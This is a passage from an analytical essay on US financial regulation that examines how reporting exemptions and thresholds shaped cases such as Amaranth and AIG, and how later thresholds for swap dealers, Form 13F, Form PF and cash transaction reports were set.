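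ICE had no limits on traders' positions and did not routinely report those positions to the CFTC. It had to keep records, give the CFTC summary data and pass on complaints. The CFTC could demand more through a "special call", but it first had to recognize that it needed the information.

Amaranth's largest position in a single month was about 100,000 contracts. They represented a trillion cubic feet of gas, or 5% of what the United States used in a year. The fund gained or lost $10 million for each one-cent change in the price. NYMEX reviewed Amaranth's holdings on 24 July. The table compares the positions NYMEX could see with those the subcommittee later reconstructed. A minus sign marks a short position, which gains when the price falls.

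| Contract month | On NYMEX | On ICE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | −54,074 | −16,879 | −70,953 |
| October 2006 | 24,136 | −21,881 | 2,255 |
| January 2007 | 48,692 | 25,605 | 74,297 |
| March 2007 | 32,549 | 2,459 | 35,008 |

Amaranth's real position for January was about 50% larger than the one NYMEX could see. For October, NYMEX saw a large bet on rising prices when the fund had almost no net position. An official with half the data could not have made even a rough correction, because the missing half sometimes added to the visible position and sometimes offset it.

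On 8 August NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its September position, which was about 45% of the outstanding futures for that month. Amaranth's traders moved much of it into October. Two days later NYMEX told the fund that its October position, now 63% of the total, was also unacceptable. By 11 August Amaranth had cut its September position to about 29%, and NYMEX was satisfied. But Amaranth had increased its matching positions on ICE. By the end of the month it was short about 100,000 September contracts, most of them on ICE. On 28 August, the day before the contract expired, it sold more than 37,000 September contracts on ICE, over 40% of that day's trading on ICE's electronic exchange.

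Amaranth's traders knew they could benefit from the difference between the exchanges. In April Brian Hunter, who ran Amaranth's energy trading, told another trader that it was nice that ICE had no limits at expiration. When Amaranth's lead energy trader later predicted that a jump in the September contract's final price would bring CFTC inquiries, the reply was, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

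Gas prices fell sharply soon afterwards. Amaranth's gas positions lost more than $2 billion between the last week of August and the middle of September, and the fund had to sell everything.

Reports from ICE would have shown NYMEX and the CFTC Amaranth's true positions, but there is good reason to doubt that either would have used them in time to prevent this. In June NYMEX already knew that Amaranth held between 41% and 79% of the futures for several delivery months, and in July it found a share of 81% for one distant month. Yet it had repeatedly raised the fund's permitted levels. Its officials took comfort from a second calculation, which compared Amaranth's whole NYMEX position with all the exchange's futures, options and swaps. This reduced the 79% to 39% and the 81% to 41%. They also worried mainly about contracts close to expiry. With hindsight, the subcommittee thought that the concentrations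 visible by the end of May were reason enough to act.

The CFTC could not have ordered Amaranth to reduce its positions on ICE, however much it knew about them. It also had too few people to read the data. It had about 450 staff in 2007, the same number as when it began in the 1970s, although trading volume had quintupled in the previous ten years. In early 2007, ICE voluntarily started sending the CFTC details of every transaction, and CFTC staff had to combine them with NYMEX's records by hand.

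The harm to outsiders is disputed. The subcommittee's majority concluded that Amaranth had pushed winter gas prices far above summer prices, so that utilities, and eventually households, paid too much. The minority staff thought that the fund may at times have been following the market, and that prices may have dropped in September because the hurricane season was ending quietly and forecasters expected a warm winter. Giberson's *Amaranth Autopsy* similarly attributes the fund's fortunes to luck with the weather, which was good in 2005 and bad in 2006. The minority staff still supported the recommendation to regulate ICE like NYMEX, because they thought an agency that oversees a market needs to see all of it, regardless of how far Amaranth had moved prices.

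### The repair of 2008

Congress closed part of the gap in 2008 with a provision in a farm bill that let the CFTC designate a contract on an exempt electronic exchange as having a significant role in setting prices. The exchange then had to monitor trading in that contract, apply position limits or accountability levels, and provide reports on large traders.

This exemption was partly discretionary, because it depended on the CFTC making the designation. The 2000 Act had contained a weaker provision of this kind, which required an exempt market to publish its prices and volumes if the CFTC found that it played a significant role in setting cash prices. By mid-2007 the CFTC had never made that finding about any market.

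The new rules were also limited to the electronic exchanges. Two companies could still arrange an energy swap privately, or by telephone through a broker, without reporting it. The Senate minority staff had warned in 2007 that regulating the exchanges might push traders towards these private and brokered markets, which were even harder to observe. The new rules did not cover credit default swaps either.

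### Credit default swaps and AIG

A credit default swap resembles insurance against a default, except that the buyer does not need to own the insured debt. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading Fueled the Lending Frenzy* (Lincoln 2012), a paper for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites official figures that put the notional amount of these swaps at $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 and $58.2 trillion three years later. Stout, using figures from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the notional amount of the whole over-the-counter derivatives market at about $88 trillion at the end of 1999 and more than $670 trillion in 2008.

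Officials could see from the worldwide total that the market was growing very fast, but the total did not show which firms would lose money or whether they could pay. American International Group (AIG), the world's largest insurer by assets, was one of the firms that could not pay. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) identifies a little-known London division, AIG Financial Products, as the main culprit.

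That division had sold swaps on about $500 billion of debt. Most of them, by notional amount, covered loans held by European banks and other corporate debt. A much smaller group covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that bundled other securities, many of them backed by risky American mortgages. AIG's models put the chance that it would ever have to make a payment at 0.15%. Lincoln writes that the company regarded the fees as virtually free money and did not keep adequate reserves.

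The danger was that buyers of the swaps could later demand collateral from AIG. It did not have to put any up when it sold them, largely because it had an excellent credit rating. If AIG had insured $1 billion of CDOs and their market price fell by a fifth, the buyer might demand about $200 million as security against AIG's failing to pay, even if no CDO had defaulted. A cut in AIG's credit rating could increase the demand. When mortgage borrowers began to default in large numbers, buyers demanded billions of dollars in collateral at once, and AIG did not have the money.

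On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers declared bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve rescued AIG the following day with about $80 billion, and the public commitment eventually reached as much as $182 billion. Stout writes that banks stopped lending to one another because they feared that borrowers might already be insolvent because of bad derivatives bets. Christopher Cox, the chairman of the SEC, told the Senate banking committee that month that the market for credit default swaps was a "regulatory black hole". No law had required AIG or its customers to give the authorities a list of the swaps, so the officials deciding whether to let AIG fail had no routine way to find out who would lose money and how much.

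Before the crisis, dealers and a group of their supervisors had reduced a backlog of unconfirmed trades and set up a central repository for data on credit default swaps. The IMF judged in 2010 that these and other improvements had probably helped the market run more smoothly during the crisis, but that OTC derivatives had still contributed to the damage.

It is less clear that earlier reports would have kept AIG out of trouble. AIG's $500 billion was under 1% of the notional amount of all credit default swaps at the end of 2007, so an official who ranked firms by size would probably have looked at the big dealers first. But a dealer normally buys about as much protection as it sells, whereas AIG sold far more than it bought. A useful report would have had to show this imbalance and show that AIG's customers could demand cash when prices fell. Even then, officials would have had to doubt both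 AIG's credit rating and the ratings of the securities it insured, and I suspect few would have done so in 2005.

Reports might have made more difference in September 2008 itself, when officials needed to identify the banks that depended on AIG's promises rather than make predictions. They could have done that from a list of contracts.

A capital requirement would have been a more direct remedy than a reporting duty. Lincoln notes that if state regulators had treated these swaps as insurance, sellers would have had to hold reserves, and nobody could have bought a swap on a security they did not own. AIG would then have had to set money aside whether or not any official understood its positions.

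Two further facts count against blaming the exemption alone. First, AIG owned a savings bank, so the federal Office of Thrift Supervision already supervised the whole group and could have asked about the London division's swaps without any new law. Second, AIG was also losing money through its life insurance companies, which lent out bonds in return for cash and invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. When the borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back, AIG could not raise it without selling the securities at a heavy loss. These loans were not swaps and had nothing to do with the 2000 Act. Stout says that state insurance regulation played no apparent part in the crisis because AIG lost its money on derivatives elsewhere in the group. That is a fair description of the swaps, but it omits the losses from bond lending.

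### The Inquiry Commission and its dissenters

Congress asked the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the financial crisis. Six of its ten members endorsed the main report in January 2011, including Brooksley Born, who had tried to review the swaps exemption in 1998. Born (2013) summarises the majority's view that decades of deregulation, and failure to regulate new markets, firms and products, had made the financial system extremely fragile. According to Stout, the Commission found that the 2000 Act was an important factor among many others. The chairman of the CFTC similarly told the Commission that derivatives "played a central role" in a crisis with many causes (Gensler 2010, *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*).

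Keith Hennessey and two fellow commissioners dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey, Commissioner*, Hennessey (2011) objects to single-cause explanations, and lists unregulated OTC derivatives, housing policy and Wall Street greed among the popular ones. Derivatives could still have done serious harm on this view. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, disagreed much more sharply and blamed government housing policy. In his view, it had forced the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to accept riskier loans and had lowered lending standards throughout the industry.

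If Wallison was right, the mortgages would have gone bad regardless of how the law treated swaps. But this does not settle who would have borne the losses, or whether anybody would have known in time. RISMedia's *Did Credit Default Swaps Cause the Failure of Major Institutions* (2016) describes a report from the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, which concludes that credit default swaps may have amplified the crisis but did not cause it.

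Lincoln thinks AIG's swaps had an amplifying effect and also helped to pay for the bad mortgages in the first place. Wall Street created $700 billion of CDOs containing mortgage securities between 2003 and 2007, and investors bought them more readily because they could insure them with swaps. Some effect of this kind seems plausible, though Lincoln does not estimate how many of the loans lenders would have made without the swaps.

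Several of the officials who had opposed Born's review also changed their minds, and Lincoln collects their statements. Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official in 1998, called the rules on derivatives in 2008 "manifestly inadequate", though he added that he could not have foreseen how the market would change. Robert Rubin said that he had agreed with Born all along but that the industry's opposition had been insurmountable. Alan Greenspan, who had put most weight on market discipline, admitted to "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders. Bill Clinton regretted having accepted that only sophisticated investors traded derivatives, because if enough of their bets went wrong, everybody else would suffer too. These admissions are stronger evidence about the arguments of the 1990s than about reporting, since a person can regret leaving a market unregulated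 without believing that a quarterly return would have saved it.

### Stout's case that enforceability mattered most

Stout, a law professor, puts the 2000 Act at the centre of the crisis, but her reason has little to do with missing information. She argues that a derivative is literally a bet. If an airline worried about fuel costs bets that oil prices will rise, the bet reduces a risk the airline already has. If two hedge funds make the same bet because they disagree about oil prices, they create a new risk.

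According to Stout, judges for centuries enforced contracts that hedged a real risk but not those that were purely wagers on prices. Speculators therefore moved to exchanges, where members guaranteed one another's contracts through a clearing house and so had a strong incentive to limit the risks they guaranteed. Federal law later had a similar effect by banning futures trading outside exchanges. The exemptions of 1989 and 1993 loosened these restrictions for swaps, and the 2000 Act removed them for nearly all financial derivatives, so any large enough party could speculate privately and have a court enforce the contract.

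Stout thinks a problem in American mortgages became a worldwide crisis because the law did not limit bets on them. Owners of the subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 could lose at most $1.3 trillion, the total amount of those mortgages, but people betting on them could lose more. If four firms each sell a swap on the same $100,000 bond, they can lose $400,000 between them when it defaults. The buyers gain what the sellers lose, so society as a whole does not lose $400,000. But if the sellers cannot pay, the damage spreads to buyers who thought they were protected.

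If Stout is right, a reporting duty would have been a poor substitute for the old law. Courts' refusal to enforce bets would have discouraged people from making them, while a report only records a bet already made. She also scorns the idea that better-informed officials will spot the next crisis, since the Treasury and the Federal Reserve both missed the risks that led to the one in 2008.

Stout's argument about incentives seems to me stronger than her evidence about growth. She calls the market's expansion after the 2000 Act immediate and explosive, but the Commission's figures show notional amounts growing by a little under 30% a year between 2000 and 2008. The industry survey that the CFTC quoted shows growth of about 45% a year between the end of 1994 and mid-1997. The survey covered fewer kinds of contract, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest a sudden acceleration. Most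 of the market in 1999 consisted of interest-rate swaps and other contracts that she herself describes as already exempt. Credit default swaps fit her account better, since their notional amount more than doubled each year from 2004 to 2007.

The old rule would also have allowed some of the dangerous swaps. A bank that owned a CDO and bought protection from AIG was hedging, so a court would presumably have enforced the contract. Lincoln cites an estimate that by 2008, people who did not own the underlying asset held three or four swaps for every one held by an owner. On that estimate, a ban on pure wagers would have removed 75% to 80% of credit default swaps, but it would not have ensured that AIG could pay its remaining customers.

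Stout also claims that the act was both necessary and sufficient to explain the crisis, which goes too far. She uses Long-Term Capital Management to show that derivatives speculation can threaten the financial system without bad mortgages. But that fund got into trouble in 1998, two years before Congress passed the act, so the act was not necessary for a derivatives disaster. Her case is more convincing as an argument about the whole series of exemptions from 1989 onwards.

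### Drawing conclusions from failures

The American swaps market operated without reporting from 2000 to 2008, so any claim about what reports would have done is a guess, though some guesses are better than others. The gas market is the closest thing to a comparison, because the same traders could make the same bet on NYMEX, which reported, or on ICE, which did not. When NYMEX applied pressure, Amaranth moved to ICE, and its traders' messages show why. The move is direct evidence that an exemption can attract the activity a regulator is trying to control.

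Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of reporting, because ICE had neither position reports nor position limits. Hunter liked the absence of limits, while the other trader was relieved that nobody monitored swaps. If Congress had required position reports from ICE in 2005 but no limits, Amaranth might have made the same trades.

Investigators obtained millions of trading records from NYMEX and ICE because Amaranth had collapsed. They had no reason to examine the many firms that used the same exemptions and did not fail. The cases in this section can therefore show that an exemption hid something important, but not how often exempt firms were dangerous or how many useless reports a regulator would have had to read to find another fund like Amaranth. To estimate those numbers, a regulator would have needed routine reports from the firms that did not fail.

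## 2010 to 2020: reporting restored, and how its thresholds were set

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, ended the exemption of swaps from reporting. It requires one party to each swap, normally the dealer, to report it to a swap data repository, a company registered with the CFTC that stores the terms of trades for regulators to search. The public sees each trade's price and volume, but not the parties' names, "as soon as technologically practicable" after the trade, with a delay for very large trades. Under rules the CFTC adopted in 2020, a dealer has until the end of the next business day to submit the full record for regulators, and most other parties have one more day. The SEC runs a separate system for swaps on a single company's shares or debt.

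This duty has no minimum size, so the CFTC had data on small dealers as well as large ones when it later had to decide which were small enough to escape heavier regulation. Few regulators have had data on what falls below a threshold when setting it.

### What the first swap data could show

The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) describes several of the serious gaps in the early data. When the agency's staff studied the market in 2015 and 2016, they could add up notional amounts only for interest-rate and credit default swaps. By 2018 they could also add them up for currency and equity swaps, but not for swaps on energy, metals and farm products. Those contracts used many different units, grades and delivery places, and the industry had no standard way to convert them into a notional amount.

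Identifying the parties was also difficult. The staff counted 39,107 parties in the 2017 data, but 1,780 of these were invalid identifiers that they could not replace with valid ones, and one firm might have appeared under several of them. The system was meant to reveal each firm's total position, but a firm whose trades are filed under three names looks like three smaller firms.

The reporting rules also did not require parties to state why they had entered into a swap. A bank selling swaps to customers and an airline hedging its fuel costs filed the same information, although the law treats dealers and hedgers very differently. The CFTC's staff had to guess which firms were dealers from their type of business and their number of trading partners.

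### The line for swap dealers

A firm that deals in swaps must register with the CFTC, run a risk management programme, comply with margin rules, keep detailed daily trading records and follow rules on how it treats customers. The Dodd-Frank Act required the CFTC to exempt firms that do only a "de minimis", or trivially small, amount of dealing. The agency measures dealing by the notional amount of swaps a firm entered into as a dealer over the previous 12 months.

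In 2012 the CFTC and the SEC set the threshold for exempting swap dealers at $3 billion. They had data on one type of credit default swap, an official quarterly report on banks, and letters from the public. They saw merit in using 0.001% of the estimated US swap market, a ratio several of the letters suggested. At that ratio, $3 billion implies a market of about $300 trillion. The ratio measures an exempt dealer's size relative to the market but not how much harm the dealer could do.

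The agencies knew their information was poor, so they built a review into the rule. The threshold would start at $8 billion and fall to $3 billion at the end of 2017. Before then, the CFTC's staff would study the new swap data and publish a report, and the commission could then propose a different threshold. The staff finished their report in August 2016. The commission postponed the reduction twice, first to the end of 2018 and then to the end of 2019, and in November 2018 it made the $8 billion threshold permanent.

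It based this decision on a coverage analysis comparing several possible thresholds. The staff removed trades between affiliates and trades between two foreign parties from the 2017 data, which left about $221 trillion of swaps, not counting commodities. They then excluded funds, insurers, most commercial companies and others that were unlikely to be dealers. They classed a remaining firm as a likely dealer if it exceeded the threshold under test and traded with at least ten others. Finally, they counted the swaps that had a likely dealer on at least one side.

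At the $8 billion threshold, the likely dealers covered 99.95% of the notional amount and 99.77% of the trades, and dealt with 88.80% of the parties in the market. The table shows how those figures would change at other thresholds, in percentage points.

| Threshold | Notional amount | Trades | Parties dealing with a likely dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | +0.01 | +0.06 | +1.96 |
| $20 billion | −0.01 | −0.05 | −2.80 |
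| $50 billion | −0.04 | −0.42 | −5.71 |
| $100 billion | −0.06 | −0.58 | −7.61 |

The first two columns hardly change because a few very large dealers do nearly all the business. Even a $100 billion threshold looks harmless when judged by notional amount. The third column matters more to a small company that wants the protection of dealing with a regulated firm.

The CFTC used these figures to reject both a lower and a higher threshold, but it weighed them somewhat unevenly. It called the benefits of a $3 billion threshold very limited, although 680 more parties would have dealt with a regulated firm. It rejected $20 billion partly because fewer parties would have done so, but the drop of about 970 was similar in size. The commission also valued stability, because firms had already built systems around $8 billion, but that reason would support keeping any existing threshold.

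Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the use of percentages. It argued that Congress had exempted a trivial quantity of dealing, and that billions of dollars are not trivial just because the market is enormous. It also criticised the ten-party test, under which a firm with fewer than ten counterparties did not count as a dealer. The CFTC replied that 83% of registered dealers had at least ten counterparties. This means the test would have missed the other 17%.

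A dangerous firm can still be exempt when coverage is 99%, as AIG was dangerous with only a small share of credit default swaps. But the $8 billion threshold limits how much swap dealing any one exempt firm can do in a year. At that limit, a dealer would have needed more than 60 years to sell as many swaps as AIG did.

The case for the $8 billion threshold was weakest for commodities. A registered dealer took part in more than 99% of trades in the main financial swaps but only about 86% of commodity trades. Americans for Financial Reform, another campaign group, pointed out that roughly half of the firms with ten or more trading partners in commodity swaps were not registered. Commodities include energy, the market in which Enron and Amaranth had got into trouble. Six senators asked why the threshold should stay at $8 billion for energy swaps when the CFTC could not calculate their notional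 amounts. The agency answered that many of the unregistered dealers were specialists whose main business was not finance, that they posed less danger to the financial system, and that some would stop dealing if they had to register. It may have been right, but it had much less evidence for these claims than for its conclusions about interest-rate swaps.

The industry's cost estimates came from parties that wanted a high threshold. SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, estimated that registration would cost each firm $8 million to $10 million initially and $2 million a year afterwards. The American Bankers Association estimated that the $8 billion threshold would cost the industry $373 million over ten years, and that a $50 billion threshold would cost $170 million less. The CFTC left the costs of complying with the dealer rules out of its own cost-benefit analysis.

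The bankers' association also wanted to replace notional amount with initial margin, the collateral that parties post at the start of a swap, because margin reflects risk. Americans for Financial Reform defended notional amount as a stable measure that does not depend on models or current prices. The CFTC kept notional amount but said it might study a risk-based measure later. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception* (2018) supported the $8 billion threshold as a limited change based on extensive data analysis.

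### The $100 million line for large investors

An older reporting duty shows how much a threshold can depend on the index used to update it. Since the 1970s, investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares and similar securities have had to list their holdings every quarter on Form 13F, which the SEC publishes. Congress set this threshold by law in 1975, and in July 2020 the SEC proposed raising it to $3.5 billion (Schulte Roth & Zabel, *SEC Proposal to Substantially Reduce Form 13F Reporting Obligations*, 2020).

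The SEC had compared several ways of updating the threshold, based on consumer prices, stock market returns, the number of filers and the size of the stock market. US consumer prices rose almost fivefold between 1975 and 2020, so adjusting for them would have put the threshold a little below $500 million. The SEC chose the growth of the stock market, which multiplied the threshold by 35. According to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Proposes to Increase Form 13F Reporting Threshold* (2020), the agency reasoned that Congress had wanted reports from managers who were large relative to the whole market.

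It is sensible to choose an index based on the threshold's purpose. Prices or wages are a better guide if the purpose is to spare firms whose compliance costs are large relative to their income, while a threshold meant to find investors big enough to move the market should grow with the market. This approach is difficult to apply to Form 13F because the form has several uses. For example, companies use it to learn who owns their shares, and a small company may care about a manager who is unimportant to the market as a whole.

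The proposal would have exempted about 4,500 managers, or 89.2% of those filing. Roughly 550 would have remained, and they accounted for 90.8% of the reported value. The SEC supported the proposal by comparing its coverage with that of 1975. The duty then covered managers with about 75% of the shares that institutions owned, and under the new threshold it would cover about 75% of the whole US stock market. These percentages have different denominators, since institutions owned only part of the market in 1975. A comparison with 1981, when the reports covered 40% of the whole market, is better and more favourable to the proposal.

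Allison Lee, an SEC commissioner, objected that the public would lose access to reports from managers with about $2.3 trillion in assets, and that the agency had greatly overstated the savings. She also raised a legal problem. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel, the statute sets the threshold at $100 million "or such lesser amount" as the SEC may choose, which seems to let the agency lower the threshold but not raise it. Many public comments were hostile too. InvestmentNews' *Critics pummel SEC effort to boost reporting threshold for money managers* reports that even the Investment Adviser Association, whose members would have saved money, thought the increase too large and suggested $500 million, which is close to the original $100 million adjusted for consumer prices. The SEC did not adopt its proposal.

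### Private funds and Form PF

The Dodd-Frank Act also created a reporting duty for advisers to private funds, which include hedge funds and private equity funds. SEC-registered advisers that manage at least $150 million in private funds report to the SEC on Form PF. The reports are confidential, but regulators share them with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior officials that watches for threats to the whole financial system.

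Form PF has more than one threshold. An adviser just above $150 million files a basic annual report. One with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds counts as a large hedge fund adviser and files a more detailed report every quarter. Separate thresholds apply to large advisers of private equity funds ($2 billion) and liquidity funds ($1 billion), which resemble money market funds. Tiers like these reduce the harm from a badly placed threshold, because an adviser below a higher threshold still reports something.

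In February 2024 the SEC and the CFTC adopted amendments to Form PF that would require advisers to supply better information about their funds' ownership, strategies and exposures. Advisers were to start using the new form on 12 March 2025, but the agencies postponed that date to 12 June 2025, then to 1 October 2025, and then to 1 October 2026. The CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) describes a fourth extension, dated 31 August 2026, to 1 July 2027. Until then, advisers can keep filing the old version.

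In April 2026, the agencies proposed raising the basic threshold from $150 million to $1 billion, which would exempt many advisers altogether, and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion (SEC, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Propose Significant Amendments to Private Fund Reporting Requirements* notes that the thresholds for large private equity and liquidity fund advisers would stay the same. The public had until 23 June to comment, and the agencies were still considering the comments at the end of August.

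The argument for the increase again rests on coverage. The agencies estimate that the share of registered advisers who must file would fall from 70% to 40%, while the share of private fund assets covered would fall only from 96% to 94%, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The higher threshold seems well suited to following the industry's assets, but less clearly suited to finding the next fund that has borrowed too much, since a fund's size does not show how much it owes.

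The higher tier may matter more. Amaranth had about $8 billion before it collapsed, which is between the current threshold for large hedge fund advisers and the proposed one, so an adviser of that size would send regulators much less detail under the proposal. The comparison is rough, because Form PF counts assets bought with borrowed money and Amaranth might have been larger by that measure.

The latest extension lets advisers avoid paying for changes that the agencies may soon cancel. The CFTC and SEC admit that if something serious happens in the markets before July 2027, regulators will not have the new information. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, had objected to the third extension in September 2025. FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* reproduces her statement, in which she accused the agency of delaying the amendments for "as long as it takes"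 to undo them. Repeated postponement works much like an exemption, except that an agency can postpone a duty without arguing that the duty is wrong. The agencies did not invite public comment on the fourth extension.

### The $10,000 cash report

US financial institutions must tell the Treasury whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. As prices rose, the duty spread to transactions that were much smaller in real terms, though nobody had decided to extend it. The number of reports grew from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, although better software for detecting large transactions may also have contributed.

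Investigators never open most of these reports. Institutions filed more than 167 million between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the Treasury's main search system. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. When the GAO included those systems, it found that agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports in 2023 alone.

The official estimate is eight minutes and about $3.40 per report. At that rate, the 2023 reports cost about $71 million, or about $63 for each report that was later opened. Several banks told the GAO that the true cost was between $10 and $81 per report. At $81 each, the 2023 reports would have cost about $1.7 billion.

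Reports that nobody opens may still be useful, because investigators search the whole database for a suspect's name and can't know in advance whose name they will need. The count of opened reports is also imprecise, since an investigator can read a summary in the search results without opening the report, or download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. In the GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies, an estimated 91% considered the reports important to their work and 76% thought a higher threshold would harm it. But 90% also said they could have instead used suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they think a transaction may involve a crime, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

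A $20,000 threshold would have reduced the number of reports filed in 2023 by 65%, and a threshold that had kept up with inflation would have reduced it by at least 90%. The case for raising the threshold resembles the coverage arguments for swaps and private funds, but the benefits of reporting are distributed very differently. The largest swap dealers account for nearly all the swaps, whereas large cash transactions are only slightly more interesting to investigators than small ones. In 2023 agencies opened 3.4% of the decade's reports on amounts above $50,000 and about 2.2% of those on smaller amounts. They also opened more reports on amounts up to $20,000 than on all larger amounts, so raising the threshold to $20,000 would have removed most of the reports they used.

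Other features of a report are much better than the amount at predicting whether agencies will use it. Agencies opened 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, but 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. They were less interested than average in reports on grocery stores, restaurants and petrol stations, which take a lot of cash for ordinary reasons. This suggests exempting more businesses like these rather than raising the threshold for everyone. Banks can already exempt some customers, but many large banks rarely do, because proving that a customer qualifies costs more than filing the reports.

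The GAO recommended that the Treasury reduce the number of unused reports by raising the threshold or widening the exemptions. The Treasury's financial crimes office agreed, but the tax agency's criminal investigators said a higher threshold would seriously damage their work.

Congress had already ordered the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had still not published its review in July 2024, and missing the deadline had no effect on the threshold. The swap-dealer rule had a stronger review date, because its threshold would have fallen automatically if the CFTC had done nothing. The CFTC therefore had to act, although it first used its power to postpone. Agencies can instead index a threshold from the start. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) indexed its definition of a small investment firm, which it had not updated for nearly 30 years and will now adjust for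 inflation every ten years. Its proposal for Form PF is weaker, since staff would only assess the threshold about every five years, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026).

### The crying-wolf model

Another objection to a low threshold, besides the cost to filers, is that too many reports are hard to use. In its testimony *Money Laundering* (1994), GAO warned that the large volume of cash reports had made them difficult, expensive and slow to analyse. The economist Előd Takáts went further in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), with a mathematical model in which extra reports make all the others less informative.

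In the model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and decides which to report as suspicious. It pays a fine if it fails to report one that turns out to be money laundering. The government cannot investigate everything, so it relies on the reports to choose its targets. The bank knows more about its customers than the government does, but it cannot prove how strongly it suspected a transaction.

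Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 10 are money laundering. Forty transactions look very suspicious, and 8 of them are laundering. Of the 960 that look slightly odd, 1 is laundering, as is 1 of the 9,000 that look normal. Each report costs the bank $100, and investigators have time to examine 40 reports.

If the fine is $10,000, the bank reports the 40 very suspicious transactions. Each has a 20% chance of being money laundering, so not reporting it would cost the bank $2,000 on average. Not reporting a slightly odd transaction would cost only about $10. Investigators examine all 40 reports and find 8 crimes.

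If the government raises the fine to $500,000, not reporting a slightly odd transaction costs the bank about $520 on average, so it reports those as well. Investigators then receive 1,000 reports containing 9 crimes. If they cannot tell the reports apart and choose 40 at random, they will find about a third of a crime on average. With a fine of $1 million, the bank does best to report all 10,000 transactions and no longer has a reason to look at them first.

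Takáts's remedies are to lower the fine or to charge the bank a fee for each report. In the example, if a fee raised the cost of a report to $1,000, the bank would again report only the 40 very suspicious transactions, even with a fine of $500,000.

The model applies better to suspicious activity reports than to cash reports, because a bank has to use its judgement about what is suspicious, whereas cash reports are compulsory above $10,000. A computer can also search 20 million cash reports for a name without anyone reading them, so the volume matters less than it did in 1994. It still matters somewhat, because some reports combine the transactions of hundreds of people, and investigators told the GAO that these produce many false matches.

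### Staying below the line

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. With cash this is easy, because a customer with $18,000 can deposit $9,000 on each of two days. Doing so to avoid a report is a crime called structuring. US institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected cases in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. The Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony from a think tank that opposes much of this reporting, says that a transaction below $10,000 is among the most common reasons for a suspicious activity report.

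These figures show that avoidance is common, but not how much of it the threshold causes. Some of the customers may have had an innocent reason for making two deposits, and others who were avoiding the threshold probably escaped notice. Many investigators see the avoidance as useful, because a criminal who splits up his deposits behaves oddly and may attract a different kind of report. That can happen only if someone also monitors deposits below the threshold.

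Economists infer that a legal threshold is probably affecting firms' sizes if the number of firms declines smoothly with size, except for a surplus just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, applied this method to French firms between 1995 and 2007, because many French labour laws begin at 50 employees. They estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

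*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) did a similar analysis for disclosure. Many US disclosure and governance rules apply once the value of a company's publicly held shares exceeds a threshold, and the study found significant clustering of companies below several of these thresholds. From how far companies went to stay below them, it estimated that the rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. The estimate does not count what investors gain from the information.

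The CFTC expected similar behaviour from swap dealers. It argued that a $3 billion threshold would make some small dealers cut back or stop dealing, leaving their customers with less choice, though it did not estimate how many dealers would do so. One bank praised the 12-month measuring period because it gave a firm time to slow its dealing before it reached the threshold.

Regulators can make a threshold harder to avoid by counting related activities together. A swap dealer has to include the dealing of its unregistered affiliates, so it cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its business in two. Banks have to combine a customer's cash transactions from all their branches in a single day. Such rules also burden people well below the threshold. One large bank told the GAO that it records who is making each cash transaction of $500 or more, in case that person's transactions total more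 than $10,000 by the end of the day.

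## 2018 to 2023: Silicon Valley Bank, Archegos and what the new rules missed

US regulators were still phasing in or revising the rules that followed the 2008 crisis when Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm, defaulted in March 2021 and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023. Both firms had benefited from exemptions. These were part of the reason officials didn't see the danger at Archegos, but they did little to hide it at SVB.

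### The higher thresholds for banks

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve had to apply stricter rules to any banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules covered capital, liquidity (the cash a bank has or can quickly raise) and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply stricter rules to groups above $100 billion. In July 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its own closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. In 2019 it applied stricter rules to groups above $100 billion, with a lighter version for the smallest and simplest of them.

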